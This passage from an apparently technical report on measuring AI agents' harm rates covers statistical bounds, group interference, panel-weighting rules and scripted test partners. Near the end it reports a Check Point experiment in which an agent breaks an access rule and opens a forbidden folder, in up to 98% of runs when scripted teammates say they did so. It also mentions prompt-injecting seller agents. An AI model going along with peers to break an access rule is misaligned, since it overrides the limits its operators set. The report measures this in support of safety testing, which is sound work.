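and since u can be anything from 0 to 1, H lies between (1 − e)P and (1 − e)P + e. With P = 4.0% and e = 5%, the range is 3.8% to 8.8%. Its width is e, so a gap of 5% in the panel leaves five percentage points of uncertainty, however many tests the company runs against the types it has. With the earlier ranges on the weights included, H lies between 1.9% and 13.9%.

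Manski proposed this same bound in 1989 for surveys in which some people do not answer. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had suggested a similarly cautious treatment of non-response in 1954, but Cochran later wrote that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Many researchers still prefer a single number, which they usually get by assuming that data are *missing at random*, meaning that whether an outcome is missing does not depend on its value. For the panel, this amounts to setting u equal to P, which returns the estimate to 4.0%.

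Manski replies that a wide range is sometimes the honest result. Stronger assumptions can narrow it, but they make the conclusions less credible, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Missing at random is a particularly strong assumption for counterpart agents. An agent may be absent from the panel because it uses a new technique or because its owner does not want anyone to examine it, and agents absent for either reason could have a higher harm rate. A weaker assumption is that no absent type is worse than the exploiters, which caps u at 40% and H at 5.8%. Even that could be false, since an attack that nobody has tried yet may succeed more often than those in the panel.

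Two tests of the same agent can also narrow each other's range. Suppose another tester's panel covers 96% of encounters in the same market and gives an estimate of 2.5%. That test puts H between 2.4% and 6.4%. If both tests' ranges are valid, H must lie in both, so it is between 3.8% and 6.4%. If the two ranges did not overlap, at least one tester would have made a wrong assumption, perhaps about how much of the market the panel covers.

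The remaining difficulty is estimating e. When an ecosystem already exists, the Good–Turing method can estimate e from random draws as the share of draws that belong to a type seen exactly once. If 1,000 encounters drawn at random from a marketplace's log include 30 types that appear only once, about 3% of future encounters will be with types not seen so far. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to failures that have not yet appeared in testing. Its upper bound remains valid even if a developer checks it after every test and stops testing as soon as the bound is low enough.

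The method needs test inputs drawn at random from deployment conditions, or from a source that differs from them in known ways. A panel assembled by hand meets neither requirement. If each type appeared in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of e would be a meaningless 100%. Li and colleagues also prove that the probability of an unseen failure cannot rise as testing continues, provided the deployment distribution is fixed. But in a market where vendors keep releasing agents, e can grow after the test. Before the ecosystem exists, a tester can only assume a value for e and report how the bounds change with it.

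### Groups of agents

Harm can depend on the whole group, as in the earlier example of a purchasing agent that plays three sellers off against one another. Statisticians call this *interference*, and *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (2026) allows for it by letting each participant's outcome vary with who else is in the group. When there is interference, a weighted average of the harm rates for single partner types can be badly wrong, even if all the weights and rates are right.

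*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates that show how large the error can be. In its game, six agents contribute to a shared pool, and the group fails if the pool misses a target. Six copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite missed the target in none of 60 games. When an agent running Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, replaced one of the six, the group missed the target in 19 of 30 games (63%).

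Take a Gemini agent as the focal agent, and suppose that each of its five partners is independently a Qwen agent with probability q and otherwise another Gemini agent. With f(k) for the failure rate in a group with k Qwen agents, the overall rate is

H(q) = Σₖ C(5, k) qᵏ (1 − q)⁵⁻ᵏ f(k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the five partners are Qwen agents. *Doubly Robust Estimation in Observational Studies with Partial Interference* (2018) uses an average of this form for treatments that also affect other members of a group. If q is 5%, the chance of exactly one Qwen partner is 20.4%, which contributes 0.204 × 63%, or about 13 percentage points. The chance of two or more is 2.3%. The two measured rates don't cover those groups, so their failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and H lies between 13% and 15%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of q.

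| Chance that a partner is Qwen | Exactly one Qwen partner | Two or more | Group failure rate | Plain weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.1% | about 3% | 1% |
| 5% | 20.4% | 2.3% | 13% to 15% | 5% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 26.3% | 26% to 52% | 20% |

The last column shows the estimate a tester would get from groups with only one type of partner. Gemini never failed with five copies of itself and always failed with five Qwen agents, in 30 of 30 games, so the plain average is q × 100%. At q = 1% or 5%, that average is about a third of the true rate or less. Huynh and colleagues also measured mixed groups, and those with two or more Qwen agents nearly always failed. The true rates are therefore near the top of each range, at about 3%, 15% and 52%.

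The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the assumption that partners arrive independently. If all five partners were always the same type, perhaps because one owner supplied them, then at q = 20% the focal agent would be in an all-Qwen group 20% of the time and in an all-Gemini group otherwise. The failure rate would be 20%, the same as the plain average. The same share of Qwen agents can thus produce a failure rate of 20% or 52%, depending on how agents form groups, so a tester needs to know how groups form as well as the share of each type.

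A plain average can also be too high. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* reports a game in which Qwen agents contributed nothing when they played among themselves. Four Claude agents, however, kept a single Qwen agent at 99.5% cooperation over 20 rounds. Two such defectors were too many for a group without an enforcer. Suppose a group of six tolerates one bad partner and always fails with two or more. The table's "two or more" column would then give its failure rate, which is 0.1% where the plain average is 1%, and 26% where the plain average is 20%.

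The bounds can also fail when an agent interacts with a group. Huynh and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, failed in 3% of games with five Claude Haiku 4.5 partners and 22% with five copies of itself, but 47% with four copies and one Claude. No weighted average of 3% and 22% can reach 47%, so the highest rate against a single type is no longer an upper bound on H. The tester has to measure the mixed groups directly, which would take 5,600 runs for four counterpart types and five partners, at 100 runs per group.

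Sampling error also matters more in groups than the four-type example suggests. Zero failures in 60 games does not prove that the failure rate is zero, and Huynh and colleagues warn against treating a constant result as proof of deterministic behaviour. An all-Gemini group with a true failure rate of 4.9% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 60 games without a failure. If that were the true rate, the overall failure rate at q = 1% would be nearly 8% instead of 3%, because 95% of the groups would contain no Qwen agent. In that case, running more all-Gemini games would reduce the uncertainty more than a better estimate of q. At q = 20%, the same correction adds less than two percentage points to a rate of about 52%, and the share of Qwen agents and the way groups form matter far more.

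## Rules for setting weights without deployment data

A tester with no evidence of how common each counterpart type is can still use a rule to derive weights from the panel or the test results. Researchers devised most of these rules to rank agents over many opponents or tasks, so a tester has to check what each rule optimises before using its weights to calculate a harm rate.

### Equal weights and the duplicate problem

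The simplest rule gives each of the n panel members a weight of 1/n. The usual defence is the principle of maximum entropy, under which someone with no reason to favour any option should spread the weight as evenly as possible. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, point out that equal weights are consistent with several different beliefs, such as that the members all differ equally from one another or that they are all alike.

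The result also depends on which agents are in the panel. In the four-type example, adding a second, nearly identical exploiter would raise the plain average from 13.75% to 19%, even though the focal agent and the market are the same. Near-duplicates can accumulate by accident, because an open-weight model may come in a dozen variants that anyone can download, while a vendor's closed agent takes weeks to obtain. A developer who wants a low harm rate could also skew the panel on purpose by adding harmless partners.

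Duplicates can distort a comparison between agents too. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, use three agents that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. The scores are log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning, so a 99% chance scores 4.6, a 1% chance scores −4.6 and an even match scores 0. Each agent's average over the three, counting itself as an even match, is 0. With an exact copy of C in the table, the averages become:

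- A: (0 + 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6) / 4 = −1.15
- B: (−4.6 + 0 + 4.6 + 4.6) / 4 = +1.15
- each C: (4.6 − 4.6 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.

B now looks like the best agent and A the worst, only because C counts twice. Elo, the rating system used in chess, has the same weakness. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one agent beats another 90% of the time. Once the table includes ten copies of a third, middling agent, the Elo ratings predict that the first agent will beat the second only 63% of the time.

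### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* as a rule that copies cannot distort. It has four steps.

1. Put the log-odds for every pairing in a table, with aᵢⱼ as the score of agent i against agent j.
2. Treat the table as a game between two imaginary players. Each picks a mix of agents, p and q, and the first player's payoff is Σ pᵢaᵢⱼqⱼ. Whatever one player gains, the other loses, which makes the game *zero-sum*.
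3. Find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixes such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, an equilibrium mix is one that no other mix beats on average.
4. If several mixes qualify, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most even. Its shares are the weights, and each agent's score is its average against that mix.

In the original circle, the equilibrium gives each agent a third of the weight. After the copy of C is added, A and B still get a third each, and the players can divide the remaining third between the two Cs in any way, because both have the same results against everyone. The most even division gives each C a sixth. B's score is −4.6/3 + 4.6/6 + 4.6/6 = 0, and the other agents also still score 0.

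Balduzzi and colleagues have a second form of the rule for agents and tasks, which a tester can adapt to harm rates. One player picks a mix of focal-agent versions to keep harm low, and the other picks a mix of counterparts to make it high. Suppose a company has two versions of its purchasing agent, with these invented conditional harm rates:

| | Quick sellers | Slow sellers | Prompt-injecting sellers |
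|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | 0.2% | 6% | 1% |
| Version Y | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

If a share s of the counterparts are slow and the rest inject prompts, the harm rate is 1% + 5% × s for X and 4% − 3% × s for Y. The two rates are equal, at about 2.9%, when s = 3/8. At any other share, one version does less harm than that, and the first player would switch to it. The weights are 3/8 for slow sellers and 5/8 for prompt-injecting ones. Quick sellers get zero weight because including them would only lower the harm. If the panel had two identical prompt-injecting sellers, they would share the 5/8.

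### Limits of Nash averaging

X and Y are equally safe under the rule. But in a market with 90% quick sellers, 9% slow ones and 1% that inject prompts, X would have a harm rate of 0.73% and Y 0.31%. The rule cannot reflect this difference because it uses no information about the market.

The weights tend towards the worst case. If the company has only one version of its agent, the second player puts all the weight on the most harmful partner, which gives an estimate of 40% in the four-type example. Similarly, when agents have a strict order of skill, the strongest gets all the weight. Balduzzi and colleagues call the method "a harsh master" and accept that an evaluator may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

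This can be an advantage when choosing difficult opponents. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used Nash averaging to pick test opponents for simulated two-a-side football. Based on the results of a million matches, only three of their ten trained teams received any weight. These three formed a cycle, in which the first won or drew 59.7% of its matches against the second, the second 71.1% against the third, and the third 65.3% against the first. A new team could not do well against all three by exploiting one style of play. But the other seven teams received no weight, regardless of how often a new team might meet opponents like them.

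Lanctot and colleagues found that weight on tasks was concentrated in the same way. With eight learning agents and 54 Atari video games, Nash averaging gave weight to only four games. When they added the scores of a human and of a player that moves at random, the weight went to four games again, but only one was from the first set. In a harm rate, the weight on a type of seller could similarly change because the company added another version of its own agent to the comparison. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language-model agents, 86.5% of the weight fell on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. With these weights, GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5.

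They also object that the rule needs scores on a common scale. On raw Atari scores, all the weight would go to a skiing game, in which every agent scores below −10,000. A tester who measures the rate of one kind of harm avoids this problem, because every rate lies between 0 and 1. The problem returns if some partners cause financial losses and others data leaks.

Small errors in the results can also change the weights sharply. Balduzzi and colleagues take three agents that beat each other in a circle and gradually make one stronger. Its weight rises smoothly from a third to a half, then jumps to one.

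Their best argument for the rule is that a plain average can hide what a test suite leaves out. They applied it to 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games, where researchers had reported better-than-human results. Under the rule, the human tied with the best agents. They concluded that the suite has too many games that suit current agents and too few that test specifically human skills.

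### When copies are evidence

Treating copies as one agent corrects for duplicates that end up in the panel by accident, but it gives the wrong forecast of how often each agent will be encountered. If a vendor installs the same selling agent in a million shops, the purchasing agent will probably meet it far more often than an agent that one shop runs. Lanctot and colleagues raise the related objection that evaluators can't give an important task more weight if their method ignores copies of tasks.

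Whether a tester should merge copies of an agent depends on how the copies got into the panel. Suppose a tester draws 100 encounters at random from a marketplace's log, and 90 involve one quick seller's agent and ten involve one slow seller's. Weighting each encounter equally gives the 0.78% calculated earlier for that mix. Merging the copies weights the two agents equally, which discards the only evidence about their shares and gives 3.1%. If the tester had instead downloaded 90 variants of the quick agent because they were free, their number would not be evidence of market share. Merging them would then be reasonable, though the resulting even split would have no evidence behind it either.

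### Voting

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combining the rankings with a voting rule. In a panel, each counterpart would rank the versions of the focal agent from least to most harm. Because the voting rule uses only the order, one counterpart's ranking can be based on money lost and another's on data leaked.

Voting rules offer different guarantees, and three of them matter most here:

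- *Condorcet consistency*: a version that wins every head-to-head count against the others comes first.
- *Clone consistency*: adding a near-duplicate of one version does not change the order of the others.
- *Population consistency*: if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, so does the combined group.

No rule that always produces a definite winner can guarantee both the first and third properties. Lanctot and colleagues favour *maximal lotteries*, which has all three because its result can be a set of probabilities. The calculation resembles Nash averaging, but the table contains majority margins. Each margin is the number of voters who prefer one version minus the number who prefer the other.

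The rankings were more stable than the Nash weights. All nine voting rules in the Atari comparison put the same agent first, and adding the human and the random player left the order of the original eight almost unchanged. Lanctot and colleagues also used 28,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, to rank human players, and then used the ranking to predict the order of finish in 3,000 other games. Copeland's rule, which relies on head-to-head comparisons, had the lowest error and was significantly better than Elo. Borda's rule, which awards points for each position in a ranking, was significantly worse than Elo. Both sets of games came from the same website and pool of players, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would predict results if the population changed.

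Duplicate counterparts still get extra weight under voting. Clone consistency covers duplicates among the candidates, but here the counterparts are the voters, so a second exploiter casts a second vote. Lanctot and colleagues leave this in deliberately because they want evaluators to control how much each task counts. The tester still has to decide how many votes each type of counterpart gets.

Rankings also discard the size of the differences between versions. Suppose one version has a harm rate of 1% against three counterparts and 40% against a fourth, while a second version has 2% against the three and 5% against the fourth. The first wins by three votes to one, even though its unweighted average harm rate is 10.75% and the second's is 2.75%. A ranking also gives the company no harm rate to compare with a release limit.

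### Small tests that allow for several sets of weights

A company that cannot settle on one set of weights may want a test that works reasonably well under several. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents RPOSST, an algorithm that builds such tests for policies, the trained programs that control players in games. For the purchasing agent, the policies would be versions of the focal agent and the test cases would be counterparts.

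The tester starts with a fixed pool of counterparts and a few existing versions of the focal agent, the *tuning policies*, and runs every version against every counterpart. The tester also lists the sets of target weights that might turn out to be right, and assigns a probability to each pairing of a version with a set of weights. The aim is to choose a small number m of counterparts, with weights v, whose results come close to those of the full test. For version j and target weights w, the error is

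| Σ vᵢhᵢⱼ − Σ wᵢhᵢⱼ |

where hᵢⱼ is the harm rate of version j against counterpart i, and vᵢ is zero for every counterpart outside the small test.

The algorithm searches for this test through a repeated game against an imaginary adversary. In each round, it proposes weights for every possible group of m counterparts and draws N pairs, each made up of a version and a set of target weights. The adversary keeps the k pairs with the largest errors, and the algorithm adjusts its proposed weights to reduce the average error on those pairs. After many rounds, it returns the group and weights that do best.

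This standard is called *k-of-N robustness*. With k = 1 and N = 100, the test guards against roughly the worst 1% of cases, while k = N gives the average error over all cases. Even the cautious setting differs from worst-case testing of the agent, because the adversary looks for the case where the small test is least accurate, which may not be the most harmful case.

Morrill and colleagues tried the method in three settings. The first was Racing Arrows, a toy game in which a faster car tries to pass a leader that tries to block it. The second used results from poker competitions in 2012 and 2017, with 12 and 15 programs respectively. The third was one-on-one racing in the video game Gran Turismo 7, with 43 trained drivers and three built-in ones. They held back between 20% and 60% of the policies, built tests of one to three opponents from the rest, and measured the errors on the held-back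 policies. The target weights were equal weights and three alternatives that put progressively more weight on difficult opponents.

RPOSST roughly matched or beat the accuracy of the best simpler method in every setting. Its clearest advantage was on the 2017 poker data. In Racing Arrows, it did about as well as a simpler method that picked two opponents to minimise the largest error and weighted them equally.

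In Gran Turismo, RPOSST reduced 46 opponents to two, and chose the same pair in 90% of 100 runs. One opponent won about half its races. The other was weaker, which helped to identify the worst drivers, who lost even to it, and the best, who almost always beat it. Testing against the pair identified the same three strongest drivers as testing against all 46. But when the researchers scored a collision as −1, every method had larger errors and RPOSST had no clear lead. Collisions are the closest thing to a harm in these trials, so it may not be possible to reduce the set of opponents as far when measuring harm rates as when measuring win rates.

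The guarantee holds for a future version whose harm rates are a mixture of the tuning versions' rates. If a new version's harm rate against every counterpart is 30% of one tuning version's rate plus 70% of another's, its error cannot exceed the larger of their two errors. New kinds of agents may not meet this condition. Suppose every tuning version has the same harm rate against seller 3 as against seller 7, so the small test leaves out seller 7. The company then moves its agent to a new model, which has a harm rate of 1% against seller 3 and 30% against seller 7. No mixture of the tuning versions has different rates against the two sellers, so the guarantee does not apply, and the small test would miss the high harm rate against seller 7.

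The guarantee does not cover new counterparts, because every set of target weights covers only the fixed pool. The trials did not test either kind of novelty, because the researchers chose the held-back policies at random from the same collection as the tuning policies. RPOSST's weights combine a few results to approximate many. They do not forecast market shares, and the tester has to supply the plausible ones at the start.

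### Near-copies and games that are not zero-sum

Two agents that run the same model with slightly different prompts are near-copies, and guarantees about exact copies don't cover them. Berriaud and Wattenhofer call such guarantees "very brittle". Their rule requires a measure of distance between panel members. It places a ball of radius r around each member. Each point inside the balls counts as one vote, split equally among the members whose balls contain it. A member's weight is its share of all the votes.

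Suppose three sellers' agents differ only in reply time, with one replying at once, one after 48 hours and one after 50. With a radius of ten hours, each ball covers 20 hours, and the two slow sellers' balls overlap for 18, so the three balls together cover 42. The quick seller gets 20/42 of the weight, or about 48%, and each slow seller gets 26%. As the slow sellers' reply times move apart, the weights change gradually until each seller has a third. Unlike in Nash averaging, every member keeps some weight, and adding a near-copy barely affects members far from it.

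The weights depend mostly on the choice of distance and radius. With a radius of one hour, the slow sellers' balls no longer overlap and each of the three agents gets a weight of one third. The rule makes explicit the tester's judgement of which counterparts are alike, and it prevents small differences between agents from causing large changes in the weights.

Two other papers extend Nash averaging beyond zero-sum games, which matters for counterpart agents because both sides can gain from a trade. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) shows why the original method fails in these games. They can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and one common way to select among them starts from the most even mix of options. If a player can choose A or B, and someone adds copies until there are b versions of B, the most even mix gives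 B a total weight of b/(1 + b) instead of 1/2. This different starting point can lead to a different equilibrium. To prevent this, Liu, Gemp and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with a measure that counts copies as one option.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids selecting an equilibrium. It rates each strategy by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it from a stable joint plan, chosen to make switching as unattractive as possible. In a non-zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors, filling the population with strategies close to paper gave scissors the highest plain average, but the deviation ratings stayed equal. However, several plans can give the same ratings, so the method does not yield a unique set of weights for a harm rate.

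Both methods let a tester include every available agent without worrying about duplicates, and they apply to a wider range of interactions than before. Neither uses evidence about how common an agent will be. The equilibrium would describe a future market only if owners chose their agents according to the payoffs in the tester's table.

### Choosing a rule for the decision

A company setting money aside for ordinary losses needs a forecast of the shares, which none of these rules provides. Equal weights come closest if the panel is a random draw from recent encounters and the market changes little.

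If hostile owners can seek out the agent, Nash averaging is a reasonable way to choose between versions, because it compares them on the counterparts that such owners would pick. If the company has only one version to assess, it can report the highest conditional harm rate. Voting is suitable for choosing between versions when the harms have no common unit, as long as someone can justify how many votes each counterpart gets and checks separately for rare but severe failures.

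RPOSST is most useful to a company that releases new versions often and cannot run the full panel on each one. The company should still rerun the full panel whenever it changes the underlying model or a new kind of counterpart appears. If anyone can submit counterparts to a public benchmark, Berriaud and Wattenhofer's weights make it harder to shift the average by submitting many near-copies. An operator who adopts these weights should publish the distance measure and the radius with the result, because a developer could otherwise choose ones that favour its own agent.

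## Experiments with scripted and specially trained partners

All of these rules depend on the company already having a panel. If suitable counterparts don't exist, a tester can make them. Scripted partners follow fixed rules that the tester writes, while specially trained partners learn behaviour that the tester rewards. In both cases the tester controls which behaviours the focal agent meets and how often, and can measure conditional harm rates against partners that aren't yet on the market.

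### Background populations in Melting Pot

DeepMind used this approach on a large scale in Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. The agents move around simple two-dimensional game worlds and do not use language. In one game, Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries grow poorly unless somebody spends time cleaning a river. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agents that had learned such a game together could cope with agents they had not trained with.

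Each test puts the agents into a game they know with a *background population*, which consists of partners they never met in training. Formally, a background population is a probability distribution g over policies. It gives the chance that each policy fills a seat in the game, so it plays the same role as the weights wᵢ. In a game with N players, m of them focal, the score is

R̄ = (1/m) Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

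where Rᵢ is the total reward of player i, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player. The expectation E averages over the random draws that fill the seats. Every draw is independent, an assumption that strongly affected the failure rate in the earlier example of Gemini and Qwen agents.

In *resident* mode the focal agents outnumber the background players, and in *visitor* mode the background players are the majority. Leibo and colleagues justify testing both with the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The share could change from one day to the next, for instance if a competitor recalls its cars. Melting Pot covers both situations but doesn't include an estimate of how likely each one is. It also has a *universalization* mode with no background players. This is a form of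 *self-play*, in which copies of the focal agent fill every seat.

The designers made the background players, which they called bots, in three steps.

1. They decided how a bot should behave and wrote a reward that would teach it to do so. For complicated behaviour, they trained several simple skills and joined them with a short program. One bot made this way cleans the river only if other players are cleaning.
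2. They trained the bots, often alongside players that pursued the game's ordinary reward, so that the bots would be used to the kind of agent they would later meet.
3. They ran each candidate with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected it if it did not behave as intended.

The first version had 21 games and about 85 tests. Leibo and colleagues tried three learning algorithms on them, each in an ordinary form and in a "prosocial" form that shared the reward among all players during training. In two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial forms of two algorithms did about as well as the ordinary forms with the partners they had trained with. With unfamiliar partners, their scores fell closer to those of a random agent. They had met only cooperative players in training, so uncooperative ones could exploit them. But in Clean Up, only the prosocial agents did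 significantly better than random.

Which form of training looks better therefore depends on how much each game and partner counts. Leibo and colleagues took simple averages and acknowledge that any ranking of the algorithms depends on how the tests are weighted.

Their main score also measures only what the focal agents earn, and an agent can earn a lot by harming others. They separately recorded what the background players earned, which was higher on average with prosocial agents. A tester interested in harm would need to measure outcomes for the background players, such as the share of games in which one of them loses more than a set amount.

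*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 games and 250 tests. It also let players have different roles, with a separate distribution of partners for each role. A marketplace would need this because the purchasing agent meets both sellers and rival buyers, and the mix of agents may be quite different in each group.

In both versions, the designers chose the bots and their numbers. For the 2022 version, they aimed for a "maximally diverse" set of incentives, with situations inspired by game theory, evolutionary biology and the economics of shared resources. This is coverage in the earlier sense, which is a reasonable aim for finding weaknesses. An average over the 250 tests is not a forecast, though, because it gives more weight to situations for which the designers happened to build more tests.

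### Held-out partners in zero-shot coordination

Melting Pot's designers had to specify each bot by hand. Language models can now do much of that work, as in recent research on *zero-shot coordination*, which means working with a partner never met in training. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to create the partners an agent trains with, and keeps a few hand-written scripts for the test.

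PopGen first prompts the model for many more descriptions of possible behaviours than it needs, then has the model select the best. Another prompt turns each description into a short program that plays the game. The same model then compares recordings of the program's play with the description. If too few recordings match, a second model suggests corrections and the first model tries again. The process stops when enough recordings match. If the attempts run out first, PopGen keeps the best version so far.

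The judge accepted only 66% of recordings on average, and 43% when the language model instead wrote a reward and a partner learned from it. A partner's label is therefore an unreliable guide to its behaviour, and a tester who makes partners either way should check how they behave before treating each one as a type.

Teiletche and colleagues tested the trained agents in four cooperative games, each with four scripted partners that they specified in advance without language models. In Overcooked, two cooks fill a pot with onions, cook soup and serve it. The table shows the average team reward with each script for agents trained with partners from PopGen, CoMeDi or self-play. CoMeDi is an earlier method that favours partners with incompatible habits, and self-play partners learned only by playing with copies of themselves.

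| Scripted partner | Its behaviour | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill only | Only puts onions in the pot | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Fill and start | Fills and starts the pot, never serves | 341 | 81 | 242 |
| Fetch and serve | Only fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Wait and serve | Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |
| Plain average | | 121 | 86 | 63 |

PopGen's agents had the highest average in all four games and did best with 14 of the 16 scripts. Their lead was clear in two games, but in the other two, including Overcooked, their range of results across five training runs overlapped with CoMeDi's.

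Scores with training partners alone would have been misleading. In Overcooked, CoMeDi's agents scored 313 with their training partners but only 86 with the scripts, a fall of 72%. PopGen's agents fell 43%, from 212 to 121. The two methods had different training partners, so CoMeDi's higher score with its own partners does not show that its agents were better than PopGen's, even at playing with partners they knew.

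Teiletche and colleagues examined 20 partners trained by self-play and found that they mostly fetched onions and almost never served. Agents that trained with them had little reason to learn to fetch onions themselves, so they produced nothing when a partner only served, which explains the zeros in the self-play column. In another game, in which two players must meet at one of four landmarks, four self-play partners together covered an average of only 2.8 landmarks, and in one run all four chose the same one. Training several partners from different random starts can therefore give a tester partners that all behave the same way.

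### What a score against four scripts supports

The Overcooked table is good evidence of particular weaknesses. Self-play training left agents unable to work with a partner that only serves, and a developer can act on that finding without knowing how common such partners are.

The ranking of the methods is less secure. The "Fill and start" script accounts for 71% of the total reward of PopGen's agents. Without it, their average would be 47 and CoMeDi's would be 88. Changing the weights of the four scripts can also reverse the order. If the two serving partners make up a share s of encounters, and each pair of partners divides its share equally, the average reward is 188.5 − 135.5s for PopGen's agents and 46 + 80.5s for CoMeDi's, so CoMeDi's agents score higher once s exceeds about 66%. The two serving scripts are also very similar. If a tester counted them as one type, PopGen's lead would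 grow from about 35 points to about 70.

Four partners would be too few even if they were drawn at random from the market. Suppose a focal agent does no harm with any of the four, over enough runs to leave no doubt about each result. If a share p of all partners would provoke harm, the chance that four random draws miss them all is (1 − p)⁴. That chance is still 5% when p is 53%, so we cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, that half the market would provoke harm. More runs with the same four partners would not change this, and ruling out any share above 5% would take 59 randomly drawn partners, none of which provoked harm.

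Teiletche and colleagues chose their scripts for variety, so not even this weak guarantee applies. They list using only synthetic partners as a limitation and say that a study with people is still necessary. They also found that the average reward in Overcooked stopped rising noticeably once an agent had trained with four distinct partners, but it is unclear how far this finding extends. They tested agents with four scripts that either fill or serve, so the results could hardly have shown an improvement with any other kind of partner.

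### A violation rate that depends on the group

In October 2026, the security company Check Point used scripts to vary the behaviour of a whole group. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by its engineer Laurmaa, describes a language-model agent on a finance team. The agent's instructions forbid it to open a folder that contains a file it needs for a report. To obey the rule, it must say that it is blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it reads updates from ten teammates on a message board. Check Point wrote all of these updates, ran each condition hundreds of times, and counted the runs in which the agent opened the folder.

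In the main experiment, some teammates first agreed to obey the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to join them. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its position, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did. Since the runs were otherwise identical, the reversals very probably caused the increase.

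These figures are conditional harm rates for three kinds of group, and a tester can weight them by any mix of the three. The shares in this table are invented.

| Mix | No reversals | Four reversals | Eight reversals | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly steady | 90% | 8% | 2% | 47% |
| Varied | 50% | 30% | 20% | 64% |
| Mostly reversing | 10% | 30% | 60% | 85% |

A real workplace would also produce groups between these three. If each of the ten teammates independently has a 10% chance of reversing, 35% of groups have no reversals, 64% have one to three, and about 1% have four or more. If extra reversals never lower the violation rate, the rate for groups with one to three reversals is between 44% and 74%, and the overall rate is between 44% and 64%. A tester who expected such groups would learn more from scripting one, two and three reversals than from repeating the run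 with eight.

Independence is doubtful for agents that share a model and a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that when one instance of a model misbehaves in a given context, others are likely to follow. If there were a 10% chance that all ten teammates reversed together, and otherwise none did, the overall violation rate would be about 50%.

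Check Point also tested open persuasion, in a series where the agent broke the rule in 33% of runs without any pressure. The rate fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction had been lifted, to 9% with arguments about costs and benefits, and to 17% with a request to return a favour. It rose to 48% when one teammate silently changed its mind. A tester who assumed that a bad influence argues for breaking rules would have written scripts that made the agent look safer than it is.

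The size of these effects may not carry over to other settings. Check Point adjusted the task until the agent broke the rule about half the time, which makes an influence in either direction easy to see. The 44% therefore does not estimate how often agents break rules at work, and it is unclear how the rise to 98% would apply to an agent that normally breaks a rule in 1% of runs. Eight reversals would raise that agent's violation rate to 2.2% if they multiplied it by the same factor, but to 39% if they shifted its log-odds by the same amount.

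Even the two baselines differ, at 33% and 44%. Laurmaa attributes this to the agent's random behaviour, but with, say, 300 runs for each baseline, chance alone would rarely produce an 11-point gap. The 33% comes from an earlier version of the test, so some detail of the set-up may also have mattered.

The source is another reason for caution. Check Point sells software that controls what agents can do, and Laurmaa's article ends by recommending it. He does not name the model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly. *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, a Japanese news report from @IT, warns that the study covers one model in one controlled situation, and that other agents and workplaces may not show the same rates.

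### Strengths and limits of scripted partners

Check Point's result would have been hard to get without scripted teammates. The scripts fixed the number, wording and timing of the reversals, which would have varied from run to run if live agents had written the teammates' messages. In the purchasing example, a tester could script one seller's agent and vary only its reply time, from a minute to an hour to three days. Any change in the rate of unauthorised deals, beyond sampling error, would then be due to the delay.

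Scripts also let a tester check an agent against behaviour that no current product shows. If the company worries that sellers will learn to delay until a spending limit changes, it can script such a seller now and fix its own agent before the tactic spreads.

This control limits how far partners can adapt. A scripted seller waits 48 hours whatever the purchasing agent does, whereas a real one could notice that the buyer responds to delay and wait longer next time. The cooking agent described at the start of the report failed only with partners that adapted. A script can also be harsher than a real counterpart, continuing an attack that the counterpart would abandon as unprofitable. Melting Pot's bots can respond to what other players do, but their designers fixed the range of responses beforehand.

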